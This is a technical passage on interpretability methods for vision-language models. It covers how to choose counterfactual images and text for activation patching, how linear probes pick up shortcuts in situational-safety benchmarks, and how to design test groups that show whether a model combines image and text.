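Replacing the text with a placeholder of a different length can distort this check, because the change in length can alter the model's activations through rounding alone. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, a study of situational safety, where a request can be harmless with one picture and harmful with another. Asking how to serve a dish, for instance, is harmless if the picture shows fresh food and harmful if the food is spoiled. Their prompts put the image first, so the image tokens could not attend to the request, and replacing the request should have left the activations at those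 tokens unchanged. In Qwen3-VL-8B, those activations changed by up to 4.98 at the last layer, because the placeholder's different length changed the order in which the hardware added numbers, and with it the rounding. Padding all versions to a common length reduced the difference to exactly zero.

Even with the lengths matched, a change in output doesn't show that the text was useful. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes, which classify an activation vector using a weighted sum of its numbers, to predict whether a case was unsafe. They then kept the probes' weights fixed and swapped the requests on two benchmarks where the request has no bearing on the label. The swap still flipped 6 to 32% of the predictions.

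They next trained new probes on activations from runs with a placeholder in place of the request. In 12 of 16 settings, these did at least as well on unseen images as probes trained with the real request. The largest gain from the real request was below 0.02 AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a random unsafe case scores above a random safe one (0.5 is chance). Patching experiments can mislead in the same way, because copying activations from a run with another question may change the answer even if the question wasn't needed to answer correctly.

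### Training a probe on one input

A blind run shows what the model does without the image. Training a classifier on only the image or only the text shows what information that input contains, including regularities that the model wasn't given.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, split a benchmark's questions into five parts, trained the text-only model Qwen2-7B on four of them, and scored it on the fifth. On VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, training raised the text-only score from 24.7 to 42.7, partly because "2" is the right answer to more than half of the counting questions. An ordinary blind test, which scores a model without the images and without this training, would have missed the problem. The untrained model scored almost the same on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) as on MMStar (24.2),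 a benchmark whose designers selected questions that need the image. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench multiple-choice questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

The blind run can also reveal questions that are answerable without the image but that the trained probe misses. On the college-level questions in MMMU, Qwen2-7B still scored about 34% after training, but the larger GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, presumably from subject knowledge. A researcher needs both checks, and the blind run should use the model whose circuit is under study.

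In an extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists and every large VLM they compared it with.

The image needs the same check. Barrios and Barrios found that a rule based only on image size correctly labels 82.3% of the cases in the chat part of MSSBench, a situational safety benchmark. The rule labels a case unsafe if the image's longest side exceeds 640 pixels. This works because the safe images come from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and the unsafe ones come from a web search. The rule tied or beat six of the seven commercial models they tested.

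A VLM that wasn't trained on MSSBench is unlikely to have learned this rule. But a probe, a trained mask that selects the circuit's components, or anything else the researcher fits to the benchmark can learn it. Fine-tuned models can also learn such rules. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 new questions written with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so a circuit study of that model would examine a task the model had largely learned to do without the video.

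### Measuring what the labels require

Some shortcuts are visible in the labels before anyone runs a model. Zhang and colleagues compute the conditional entropy of the label given the image, which measures how uncertain the label remains once the image is known:

$$\hat H(Y\mid I)=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,H_{\text{bin}}(p_i),\qquad H_{\text{bin}}(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of cases with image $i$, $N$ is the total number of cases, and $p_i$ is the share of the image's cases that are unsafe. If each image keeps the same label across all its requests, the entropy is 0 bits and the request adds nothing. If every image is safe with half of its requests and unsafe with the other half, the entropy is 1 bit. Repeating the calculation with cases grouped by request instead of by image tests whether the image adds anything.

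Zhang and colleagues applied this measure to five public benchmarks. They also trained a classifier on simple colour statistics of the images to see whether safe and unsafe ones differ before any VLM processes them.

| Benchmark | Cases | Images | Images with several requests | Entropy given the image (bits) | AUROC from colour statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSCBench | 1,788 | 1,751 | 29 | 0.00 | 0.593 |
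| MSSBench | 1,200 | 578 | 578 | 0.00 | 0.586 |
| MOSSBench, type 2 | 76 | 76 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.895 |
| VLGuard | 1,558 | 999 | 557 | 0.716 | 0.989 |
| MMSafeAware | 1,452 | 445 | 236 | 0.045 | 1.000 |

They conclude that all five have a shortcut on the image side, though the zeros in the table don't all mean the same thing. Every MSSBench image appears with several requests and its label never changes, so the image determines the label. In VSCBench, nearly every image appears only once, so its entropy is automatically zero.

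For these two benchmarks, a better test is whether a probe without access to the request can label new images. Probes on the image tokens did so with an AUROC of 0.876 to 0.899. They may well have detected real hazards, which would be a good use of vision, but a circuit that did the same would be using only the image.

The two VLGuard figures are inconsistent. An entropy of 0.716 bits means that many images carry both labels, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a table listing each image's usual label would reach an AUROC of only 0.721. An image-only classifier can't beat that table on the same cases, so the 0.989 must refer to other labels or a different selection of cases. This makes it weaker evidence about VLGuard than it seems.

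The colour classifier also shows that a failed search for shortcuts is weak evidence that none exist. It scored close to chance on MSSBench, but Barrios and Barrios could classify the examples using only the picture's size.

### Keeping each image on one side of the split

A probe has to be tested on cases that weren't in its training set. If a benchmark uses each photograph with several requests, splitting the cases by request can put the same photograph in both the training set and the test set, which lets the probe memorize the photograph's label. In MSSBench, with this kind of split, 702 of the 1,200 cases had an image that was also in the training set. Zhang and colleagues could recover every label in the test set by looking up the image's file size in bytes. When they split the cases by image, the AUROC of an image-token probe on Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 0.982 to 0.899.

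The same mistake can also push scores below chance. If an image appears with a harmless request in the training set and a harmful one in the test set, or the reverse, a probe that has memorised the image predicts the wrong label. Such probes had AUROCs of 0.11 to 0.29.

*Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop with LlavaGuard, a VLM trained to judge safety. A probe that sorted LlavaGuard's activations into three classes was right 91.3% of the time on a random split. When whole groups of related cases were kept out of training, its accuracy was 33.4%, about what guessing among three equally common classes would give.

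Circuit discovery also needs separate photographs for selecting attention heads and for testing them. If a researcher ranks heads on one set of photographs and measures faithfulness on the same set with new questions, the selected heads may be specific to those photographs.

### Pairs that share an image

One way to stop the image from revealing the label is to use every image with both labels. Zhang and colleagues used 198 photographs from MOSSBench, each with one harmless and one harmful request. A probe given only the image scores exactly 0.5 on these pairs.

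But now the request determines the label. To measure how well a probe could do with the text alone, Zhang and colleagues replaced each photograph with a gray canvas of the same size and padded the requests to the same length. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the text-only probe reached an AUROC of 0.9645, compared with 0.9390 for the probe that had both inputs. With SmolVLM2-2.2B, a smaller VLM, the figures were 0.9360 and 0.9066. After they removed every pair that contained any of 80 hazard terms, the text-only probes still reached 0.976 and 0.973 on the remaining 133 pairs, so the phrasing of harmful requests must differ in other ways too.

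Models can show the same effect without being trained on the pairs. Barrios and Barrios tested 14 open models on HoliSafe, another safety benchmark with pairs that share an image. Seven models separated safe from unsafe cases better without the image. The best text-only AUROC was 0.914.

Even when a label is meant to depend on both the image and the text, a probe may not need both to predict it. Park and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3.5-9B to detect implicit toxicity, which is harm that arises from an image and a text together. The probe was 88.2% accurate on held-out groups. But on implicitly toxic cases, it gave that label an average probability of 0.812 with both inputs and 0.824 with the text alone.

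### The four-way control

Zhang and colleagues designed groups of test cases in which neither the image nor the text alone is enough to tell whether a case is unsafe. Each group combines a safe scene and a hazardous scene with a request to act and a request to describe the picture. Only the request to act in the hazardous scene is unsafe. For example, asking how to serve spoiled food is unsafe, but asking for a description of it is fine, and so is asking how to serve fresh food. They built 600 such groups from 300 MSSBench cases.

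The main measure is how often a probe ranks the unsafe case first in its group. A probe given only the request scores the request to act the same whether the food is fresh or spoiled. The unsafe case therefore ties with a safe one, and breaking the tie at random ranks it first at most half the time. A probe given only the image cannot distinguish the two requests about spoiled food, so neither probe can score above 0.500.

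AUROC is a less strict measure here. Against the three safe cases in its group, the unsafe case ties with one and can beat the other two, so a probe with a single input can reach

$$\frac{\tfrac12+1+1}{3}=\frac56\approx 0.833.$$

An AUROC of 0.8 on this test would look respectable and would say nothing about using both inputs.

The probes that read activations from runs with both inputs ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups with Qwen3-VL-8B (layer 11 of 36) and 93.0% with SmolVLM2-2.2B (layer 7 of 24). The single-input probes did so in at most 50.0% of groups. So the activations contained information from both the image and the request.

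Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the model had to combine the image and the request. They ran the model once on the image with a placeholder request, and once on the request with a gray canvas. They then concatenated the two activation vectors and trained linear probes on the result. The model never processed the image and the request together in these runs, yet the probes reached 0.930 and 0.859.

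That leaves a margin of 2.8 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.1 for SmolVLM2-2.2B. The reported scores all match fractions of 142, so the test set probably had 142 groups, and 2.8 points would be four groups. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the joined vectors' score lies within the joint probe's uncertainty interval. At the last layer measured, the joint probes fell to 0.831 and 0.556, below the joined vectors' 0.859 and 0.803.

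### Why the separate vectors do so well

A linear probe on two joined vectors computes one weighted sum over the image vector and another over the request vector, then adds them. It is an additive model of the kind that EMAP uses as its baseline, and an additive model can rank these groups perfectly. It only has to give one point for a hazardous scene and one point for a request to act:

| | Hazardous, act | Hazardous, describe | Safe, act | Safe, describe |
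|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | unsafe | safe | safe | safe |
| Points for the scene | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Points for the request | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum ranks the unsafe case first, and a threshold of 1.5 labels all four cases correctly. Its interaction contrast is $2-1-1+0=0$, so a perfect score on this test doesn't require any interaction between image and text.

This also means that the joint probe's score of 0.958 doesn't show that the model combined the hazard with the type of request. If the activation stores each along its own direction, a linear probe can add the two, so the joint probe would succeed even if the model had only carried both to the last token. Zhang and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call the label "additively decodable".

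The errors seem to come mostly from recognising the scene. The Qwen3-VL-8B joint probe distinguished the two requests every time when the image was held fixed, but its AUROC for distinguishing the two scenes was 0.958 when the request was held fixed. A probe on separate vectors would have the same difficulty with new photographs, which may be why it falls short of the perfect score that a sum allows.

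The ball-and-cube task avoids this weakness because it is an exclusive-or ("red" is right for image A with the ball question and for image B with the cube question), which no additive model can solve. Within one group of four, every additive score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because if it gets a comparison right under one question, it gets the same comparison wrong under the other.

Even on an exclusive-or task, a probe can reach 75% accuracy without combining the image and the question. Suppose it adds one point for image A and one for the ball question, and answers "red" when the total exceeds 1.5. It then answers "red" only for image A with the ball question, and gets three of the four cases right. The researcher should therefore report AUROC or the share of groups in which all four answers are right.

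### Building the test set

A test set for the claim that a circuit combines the image with the text should use exclusive-or groups. Changing the second question turns many conjunctions into exclusive-or groups. For the fresh and the spoiled food, the questions could be "Can I eat this?" and "Should I throw this away?" The answers are yes and no for the fresh food, and the reverse for the spoiled food.

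The entropy check can distinguish the two designs. In a group of two images and two questions with two possible answers, only the exclusive-or leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer given the image alone and 1 bit given the question alone. The four-way safety groups leave 0.5 bits in each case, which is enough to pass a test that only requires more than zero.

Labelling single items by the inputs they need doesn't distinguish a conjunction from an exclusive-or, because both would be labelled as needing the image and the text together. The labels are still useful for discarding questions that one input solves. For *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had people mark 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks according to whether the image alone, the text alone, either one or only both together were enough.

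An exclusive-or still doesn't guarantee that the model uses the intended part of the image. If all the photos of spoiled food came from a web search and all the photos of fresh food came from COCO, the model could use the photo's source instead of the spoilage. The four-way groups carry this risk because their scenes come from MSSBench. The text has a similar weakness, since every request for a description comes from a list of eight. Barrios and Barrios selected 88 MSSBench pairs with matching image sizes, which lowered the size rule's accuracy to 50%, but a classifier trained on file metadata still had an AUROC of about 0.60.

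The ball-and-cube design requires the model to use the question to select an object. The food questions require less, because the model can judge the food without knowing the question and then reverse the answer if necessary.

Groups should stay whole when the researcher splits or filters the data. In the four-way control, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues put all cases linked by a shared image on the same side of the split.

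A common filter removes every question that a model answers correctly without the image. When there are only two possible answers, this can create a new shortcut. In an exclusive-or group, a model that isn't given the image answers a question the same way for both images, so it is right once and wrong once. The filter keeps only the wrong cases, so a probe could solve the task from the text alone by reversing the model's answer.

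## Choosing the counterfactual image and text

Activation patching can detect only information that differs between the two runs, so the second input determines what the experiment measures. Suppose the clean picture shows a red ball. If the second picture shows the same ball in blue, a component can have an effect only if it carries something related to the ball's colour. If the second picture is random noise, a component can have an effect because it carries the colour, the shape, the position, or the fact that the input is an ordinary picture.

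### Noise and blank images

Noise is the easiest replacement because it needs no second photograph and works with any question. Palit and colleagues used it in their BLIP tool, and *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* still added it to every image token in 2026.

The main weakness of replacing the image with random pixels is that the model may stop doing the task. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* asked Qwen3-VL-4B where a shape was in each of 400 simple drawings. When random pixels replaced the drawing, the model's most likely next word was "now" in all 400 cases. A patch that changes "now" to "left" therefore restores both the correct location and the use of a location word. Many components could help the model produce a location word without carrying the shape's position.

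The same researchers used noise to test how much information about the picture reaches the question's tokens. They ran the model on a noise image and, at every layer, replaced the activations at those tokens with the ones from the run on the original picture. The image tokens still carried only noise, so a correct answer had to come from the question's tokens. They then repeated the test with black and white images. On photographs, the model recovered the right answer this often:

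| Task | Noise | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 81.9% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Relation between two objects | 94.9% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Position in the picture | 95.8% | 96.7% | 96.1% |

On the drawings, recovery was 100% with every replacement. The gap on recognition was 14 of 144 photographs. This may be because recognition had 22 candidate answers, while the other tasks had four to six, so there were more wrong answers that stray evidence from the noise could support.

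A blank image can favour an answer too. A black or grey image is a poor choice if its colour is a possible answer. It is safer to use a colour that isn't among the answers and to repeat the test with a second such colour.

The scoring rule mattered more than the type of corruption. On the shape-position drawings, the patched run's most likely word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, although the right answer was always top, bottom, left or right. Patching closed only 8% of the gap in the right answer's probability between the noise run and the clean run. But among the four permitted answers, the right one scored highest in all 400 cases. Anyone using noise should therefore record both the model's unrestricted top answer and its choice among the permitted answers.

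### A rival photograph can reverse the result

The researchers also applied the same patch while the model processed a second image with a different correct answer. The image tokens then supported a different answer from the patched question tokens.

| Task and images | Answers that followed the patched tokens against a rival picture | Answers recovered against noise |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawings | 0.0% | 100.0% |
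| Recognition, photographs | 3.3% | 81.9% |
| Relations, drawings | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Relations, photographs | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Position, drawings | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Position, photographs | 89.9% | 95.8% |

Both experiments implicate the question's tokens in processing relations, but their results for recognition conflict. A researcher who used only noise would conclude that the model reads the object's identity from the question's tokens, while one who used only rival pictures would conclude that those tokens play no part.

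The paper's explanation is that the model normally reads the object from the image tokens and falls back on the question's tokens when the image is useless. If so, the rival picture is the better test of what the model normally uses, while noise tests what it could use. That seems right, but putting two sources in competition only shows which is stronger, and the weaker one may still contribute. The paper found no effect from patching the question's tokens one layer at a time, but it measured probabilities, which can hide a small change in logits.

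The choice of replacement matters most when the model stores the same information in more than one place. Researchers rarely know in advance whether it does, so a localisation based on noise or a blank image needs to be repeated with a real second picture.

### Unrelated and mirrored photographs

In the recognition task, the paired photographs shared a question, such as "What is the person holding?", but otherwise had little in common. Swapping them tests whether the answer depends on the picture at all. Because both inputs are ordinary photographs, the model still performs the task, but everything in the picture changes at once. A component that affects the answer may therefore carry information about the object's identity or about something that tends to appear with the object, such as a kitchen or a sports field.

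The question also has to apply to both photographs. If the second one shows an empty beach, "What is the person holding?" rests on a false assumption. The model may answer "nothing" or name an object on the sand, and the patching results will then include the components that produce that response. Unrelated photographs can also differ in size, which changes the number of image tokens in many current models, so the researcher should resize them to match.

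For questions whose answer was "left" or "right", the researchers mirrored the photograph. Qwen3-VL-4B answered between 90.5% and 100% of the questions correctly across the seven sets of originals and mirror images. Mirroring keeps every object, colour and texture, but it moves everything in the picture, so a component that tracks the dog's position will show an effect even if the question is about the cat. The synthetic drawings in the same paper avoid this problem because each pair differs only in the shape, position or relation that the question is about.

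### Photographs that differ in one property

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2024) proposes replacing noise with semantic image pairs, two real photographs that differ in one labelled property. Its method, NOTICE, draws the pairs from three existing datasets. SVO-Probes labels each photograph with a subject, a verb and an object, so NOTICE can pair a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass. MIT-States labels objects by state, such as a modern or an ancient building. The third dataset contains black-and-white faces labelled by emotion.

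Each question offered two options, for example "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" The right option came first in half of the 500 samples from each dataset. For the text, NOTICE uses symmetric token replacement, which swaps a word for another with the same number of tokens. The researchers replaced both options with two wrong ones from another question. Each experiment changed only the image or only the text.

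They tested BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, a VLM that inserts image tokens into the text sequence. With semantic pairs, restoring MLP outputs had the most effect in the middle layers. With noise, only the last MLP layers stood out, much as Palit and colleagues had found in BLIP. When they changed the text, the early and middle layers stood out.

Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the semantic pairs more reliable, partly because studies of text-only models also found that the middle layers matter. This is weak support, since a VLM could differ from a text model. Still, the comparison helps interpret the older BLIP result. BLIP's later cross-attention layers access the image again whether it is the goat picture or a noisy one, so this repeated access can't be the whole reason only the last layers appeared important when noise was used.

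The photographs in a pair also differ in more than the labelled object, since the puppy and the goat lie on different grass in different light. The paper acknowledges this and argues that image encoders recognise objects whatever the background. That would explain why the model still recognises the puppy, but the background could still affect the activations that the patch copies.

A check with generated images is more convincing. The researchers used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to redraw one part of a photograph, such as turning the sand under a sitting man into a chair. The layer-by-layer heat maps for BLIP looked very similar to those from the photograph pairs. Because a redrawn copy keeps much of the original background, this suggests that background differences did not produce the pattern across layers. The researchers did not repeat the check for individual attention heads,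 so some of the heads they identified could still be background detectors. Some generated images also changed more than intended, others had defects such as extra fingers, and the generator did better with simple words like "grass" than with "meadow".

For individual heads, the researchers looked for effects more than two standard deviations above the average on every dataset. In BLIP, one such head mattered when the image changed, one when the text changed, and one in both cases. The last of these, head 0 in layer 3, attends to the part of the image that matches a word, and the paper calls it multimodal. In LLaVA, the heads that mattered in both cases mostly spread attention away from a few image patches that otherwise attract a great deal of it. (The paper's text and its table disagree on one of the LLaVA heads, so anyone who wants to reuse the list should repeat the search.)

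An effect under both changes shows that a head responds to both inputs, not that it combines them. Even the response to both inputs is less certain, because the text change removed the right answer from the question. For BLIP, the researchers restored activations at the position of the right answer, such as "puppy", so a head could have an effect just by carrying that word from the question. The altered question also offered two options that did not fit the picture, so the image and question in the corrupted run were mismatched.

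NOTICE (2024) studied two models that were already behind the best of that year. Later studies still changed one property, but they edited photographs instead of pairing them.

### Edited images

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, object that semantic pairs can change the background or the main object along with the intended property. Their method edits only the region the question is about. GPT-4o first rewrites the question with one change, such as "red" to "green". A segmentation tool then outlines the relevant region, and the image editor PowerPaint redraws it. The researchers checked the results by eye and discarded about 10% of the edits because the edit had failed or something outside the region had changed.

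The study used 12,647 two-choice questions from GQA, sorted into three groups. Attribute questions concern colour or material, object questions ask what is present, and relation questions concern positions or actions. The models tested were LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, which uses cross-attention. In both models, patching located the link between objects in the image and the text at roughly layers 5 to 10, and the link for attributes and relations at roughly layers 9 to 15.

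This difference may partly reflect the size of the edits. Replacing a dog with a cat changes outline, texture and often colour, while recolouring a car changes only its colour. A fair comparison between the groups would need edits matched for area and for how much they change the image tokens. The paper also lists attention heads for each group, but these come from masking heads on the original images, so the edits provide no evidence about them.

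Yes-or-no questions can make a poor edit hard to notice. If a model's answer to "Is the car red?" changes from "yes" to "no" after an edit, the editor may have produced the intended green car or only a gray smudge. Asking "Is the car green?" about the edited image distinguishes the two, because only a successful edit should change that answer from "no" to "yes".

Even a successful edit can leave traces, such as a slightly blurred edge, which a component could detect instead of the new colour. To measure this, the researcher can make a sham edit, using the same tool on the same region to redraw the car in its original red, and then patch between the original and the redrawn copy. Any effect must come from the editing. The researcher can also use edited copies on both sides, so that the red car and the green car both carry the tool's traces. The control question in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style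 Vision-Language Models*, about an object that the edit left alone, checks for the effects of changes elsewhere in the picture.

### Which pairs to keep

Researchers usually discard some pairs before patching, but their rules differ. Golovanevsky and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly about the original image. BLIP answered just 16.1% of the SVO-Probes questions correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Many of the failures probably occurred because the scoring required the exact capitalisation and verb form. The BLIP results therefore apply only to the questions it answered in the expected form.

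Wang and colleagues also required the edit to change the model's answer. This guarantees an effect for the patch to restore, but it removes every case in which the model did not use the edited property. The remaining cases can show where in the model the property has its effect, but not how often the model relies on it.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* keeps a pair only if the model answers correctly for both pictures. This rule is better suited to patching because both runs then contain evidence for a known answer. For the ball-and-cube design, the equivalent is to require correct answers to both questions about both pictures. With any of these rules, the number of discarded pairs belongs in the results.

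### Images that contradict the text

An image can create several kinds of mismatch. The text may not apply to the image, as with a question about a ball and a picture of a dog. The image may contradict the text, as when a caption describes a red ball and the picture shows a blue one. Or the image may be consistent with the text and contradict only what the model learned in training, as a picture of a blue strawberry does.

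Unrelated and contradictory images are different controls, because a contradiction also engages whatever the model uses to settle conflicts. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025) tests models on images with conflicting captions. It reports attention heads that can shift the model's internal representation towards the image or the caption, and "router heads" that appear to promote the answer from whichever input the instruction asks about. Such heads could look important in a contradiction experiment but do little on ordinary inputs.

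An invented example shows how to detect them. Suppose the score is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue". A picture moves the score 3 points towards its own colour, and a caption moves it 2 points towards the colour it names. When the two disagree, a conflict component moves the score another 3 points towards the picture's colour.

| | Caption says "red" | Caption says "blue" |
|---|---|---|
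| Red ball | +5 | +4 |
| Unrelated picture | +2 | −2 |
| Blue ball | −4 | −5 |

The interaction contrast between the red and the blue ball is $5-(-4)-4+(-5)=0$, so it misses the conflict component. The component pushes towards "blue" in one conflict and towards "red" in the other, and a stronger picture plus a weaker caption would produce the same pattern. With the unrelated picture in place of the blue ball, the contrast is $5-2-4+(-2)=-3$, which reveals the component. Without the component, the two conflict cells would be +1 and −1, and both contrasts would be zero. A study that includes contradictory pairs should therefore include unrelated ones too.

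Models also differ in whether they follow the image or the text when the two conflict. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* introduced CLEVR-CONFLICT, a controlled set of images paired with text that contradicts them. LLaVA-v1.6 followed the image in 9.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 80.7%. Patching visual information on such pairs in LLaVA-v1.6 might rarely change the final answer because the text usually prevails. The same visual components could still be essential when the text doesn't contradict the image.

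In the same study, replacing MLP outputs around the layers where the model's answer stabilizes flipped the answer in 73.3% of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL had followed the text, and in 23.4% of such cases for LLaVA-v1.6. The MLPs reinforced language-based expectations only when conflicting text had activated them. A circuit found using conflicting pairs may therefore include MLPs that don't reinforce these expectations when the image and text match.

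### Images that contradict what the model knows

In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built Visual CounterFact, a dataset of objects with a well-known colour or size. For the 575 colour pairs, they collected pictures on white backgrounds and shifted only the object's hue, which preserves its texture and shading. For another 877 pairs, they reversed the relative sizes of two objects, for example making a fly larger than a strawberry.

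They asked each model about the object in the picture ("What color is this strawberry?") and about such objects in general ("What color are most strawberries?"). For the colour pairs, the accuracies were:

| Model | "This", usual colour | "This", altered colour | "Most", usual colour | "Most", altered colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1% | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2% | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
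| Janus-Pro | 86.8% | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

The two "this" columns help check the edits. The models identified altered colours almost as well as usual ones, so the recolouring did little damage. Their performance dropped more with altered sizes, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

On the "most" questions, an altered picture often drew the model away from the right answer. The researchers also applied the model's output layer to its intermediate activations to see which answer was leading at each depth. For "most" questions about altered colours, the leading answer changed at least once in 58% of cases in LLaVA-Next, 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro. For "this" questions, it rarely changed. So altered colours can create a conflict between the picture and memory inside the model, and patching will pick up components involved in that conflict.

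Objects with a usual colour, such as strawberries, are useful for studying how a model handles conflicts between a picture and its memory. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* swaps altered and usual colours to study these conflicts. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) introduced a dataset for similar work, WHOOPS-AHA!, and lists strong, consistent prior knowledge among its requirements. A study of how a model reads colours should instead use objects with no usual colour, such as balls and cups. Running the same circuit on balls and on strawberries would show which components matter only when the picture conflicts with memory.

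The four combinations in Visual CounterFact also don't adequately test whether a model combines image and text. "Blue" is right only for the blue strawberry with the "this" question. The four-way safety groups have the same structure, so here too a model can get all four right by adding one score for the picture and one for the question.

### Removing one input entirely

Some studies remove each input in turn and treat a large drop in both cases as proof that the model combines them. *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Roth and colleagues, 2026) did this with small two-layer transformers, using two types of synthetic vectors to stand in for two modalities. Each model received eight labelled examples, each made of one vector of either type, and had to label a new pair by finding the examples of the same class.

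With both types present, accuracy was 96.7%. Replacing all vectors of the secondary type with zeros reduced it to 33.6%, and zeroing the primary type reduced it to 6.3%. The researchers interpreted this as confirming cross-modal integration.

The drops show that the models needed both inputs, but an additive model can need both as well. Suppose that a model has a standing preference of 3 for "no", and that the image and the text each add 2 to "yes". With both inputs, the score for "yes" is $2+2-3=+1$, and the model answers "yes". Without either one, the score is −1, and the answer becomes "no". On questions where "yes" is right, accuracy falls from 100% to zero whichever input is missing. With neither input the score is −3, so the interaction contrast is

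$$1-(-1)-(-1)+(-3)=0.$$

Zeroing the vectors may also do more than remove information. A model that could no longer match the classes but still picked at random among the labels in its eight examples would be right at least 12.5% of the time. The accuracy of 6.3% is lower than that. It equals one in 16, and the secondary type has 16 labels by default. With the primary vectors zeroed, the model apparently no longer chose among the labels in its examples, which looks more like generic damage than the loss of one source of evidence. Replacing the vectors with real ones from another class would keep the input ordinary and provide the four cells for an interaction contrast.

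### Changing the text

The text offers finer control than the image because changing one word can change the question. The two versions should have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, the positions after the change don't line up, and patching copies activations between different words. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of text-only models, limited patching to corruptions that replace or misspell words, and discarded any pairs whose token counts still differed.

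Token counts depend on the model, because one tokenizer may split a word that another keeps whole. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) pairs one image with a safe and an unsafe prompt that differ in a single word or phrase, and checks for each model whether a pair suits single-token patching. The "this" and "most" questions in Visual CounterFact are less closely matched, since "is this strawberry" and "are most strawberries" differ in every word.

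Both versions of the question also need to suit the picture. If the picture shows only a ball, asking about a cube mixes the effect of changing the question with the effect of asking about something that isn't there.

If the prompt lists possible answers, the list should be the same in the original and counterfactual prompts. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) does this with text-only prompts. "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of" come with the same list of countries, which includes both right answers, so the correct one cannot be inferred from the list alone. NOTICE changes only the options, so its text experiment measures dependence on the listed words more than on the question.

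Even an identical list of answers can affect the circuit, since including one changed where Qwen3-VL-4B held information about the object. Every run in the main experiment should therefore use the same format.

Finally, the wording of a question can reveal the answer. For example, "What is the person holding?" rules out "giraffe". The blind run with a gray image should therefore include every version of the question. If "red" and "blue" score about equally in both the ball and the cube questions, the wording does not bias the model toward either answer.

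The options compare as follows:

| Replacement | What it isolates | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Dependence on any image content | The model may leave the task or switch to a fallback route |
| Blank image | The same, without random texture | Its colour may favour an answer, and fallback routes may take over |
| Unrelated photograph | Dependence on which picture the model receives | Everything changes at once, and the question may not apply |
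| Mirrored photograph | Left and right | Every object moves, not only the one in the question |
| Photograph pair differing in one label | Mainly the labelled property | Backgrounds and lighting also differ |
| Edited copy | One property of one object | The tool may leave traces or change other regions |
| Image that contradicts a statement in the text | How the model settles a disagreement | Conflict components look like part of the task's circuit |
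| Image that contradicts stored knowledge | Reliance on the picture or on memory | Components for recalling facts look like part of visual processing |
| Zeroed input | Whether the model needs that input | An additive model may need both inputs, and zeros can cause generic damage |
| Question with one word changed | Dependence on what the text asks | Tokens may not line up, and the new question may not suit the picture |
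| New answer options | Dependence on the listed words | The right answer may disappear from the prompt |

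## Choosing which positions to patch and in which direction

After choosing the two inputs, the researcher must decide which run receives the copied activations, and at which layers and token positions. Two 2026 studies of the same recoloured pictures made these choices differently. One concluded that patching the last token has almost no effect in VLMs, while the other found a small set of decisive attention heads at that token.

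### Restoring and inserting activations

Restoring, often called denoising, copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether that is enough to recover the clean run's answer. Inserting, often called noising, copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the model still gives that answer.

In the banana example, restoring one component raised the score for "blue" minus "yellow" from −6 to −1, half of the gap of 10. If inserting the same component's yellow-banana activation into the blue-banana run lowers the score only from +4 to +3, the component accounts for a tenth of the gap by this measure. Both figures can be correct, because the other components may supply much of the same information when they are intact.

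Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out how far the two measures differ. Let $Y(x,m)$ be the score when the component has its activation from input $m$ and the rest of the model runs on input $x$. With $c$ for clean and $k$ for corrupted, the inserting effect minus the restoring effect is

$$[Y(c,c)-Y(c,k)]-[Y(k,c)-Y(k,k)] = (4-3)-(-1+6) = -4.$$

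This quantity has the same form as the interaction contrast, with the component and the rest of the model in place of the image and the text. It is zero if the rest of the model is the same in both runs, or if the later layers add the two contributions. Otherwise, it can grow larger as the clean and corrupted activations get further apart.

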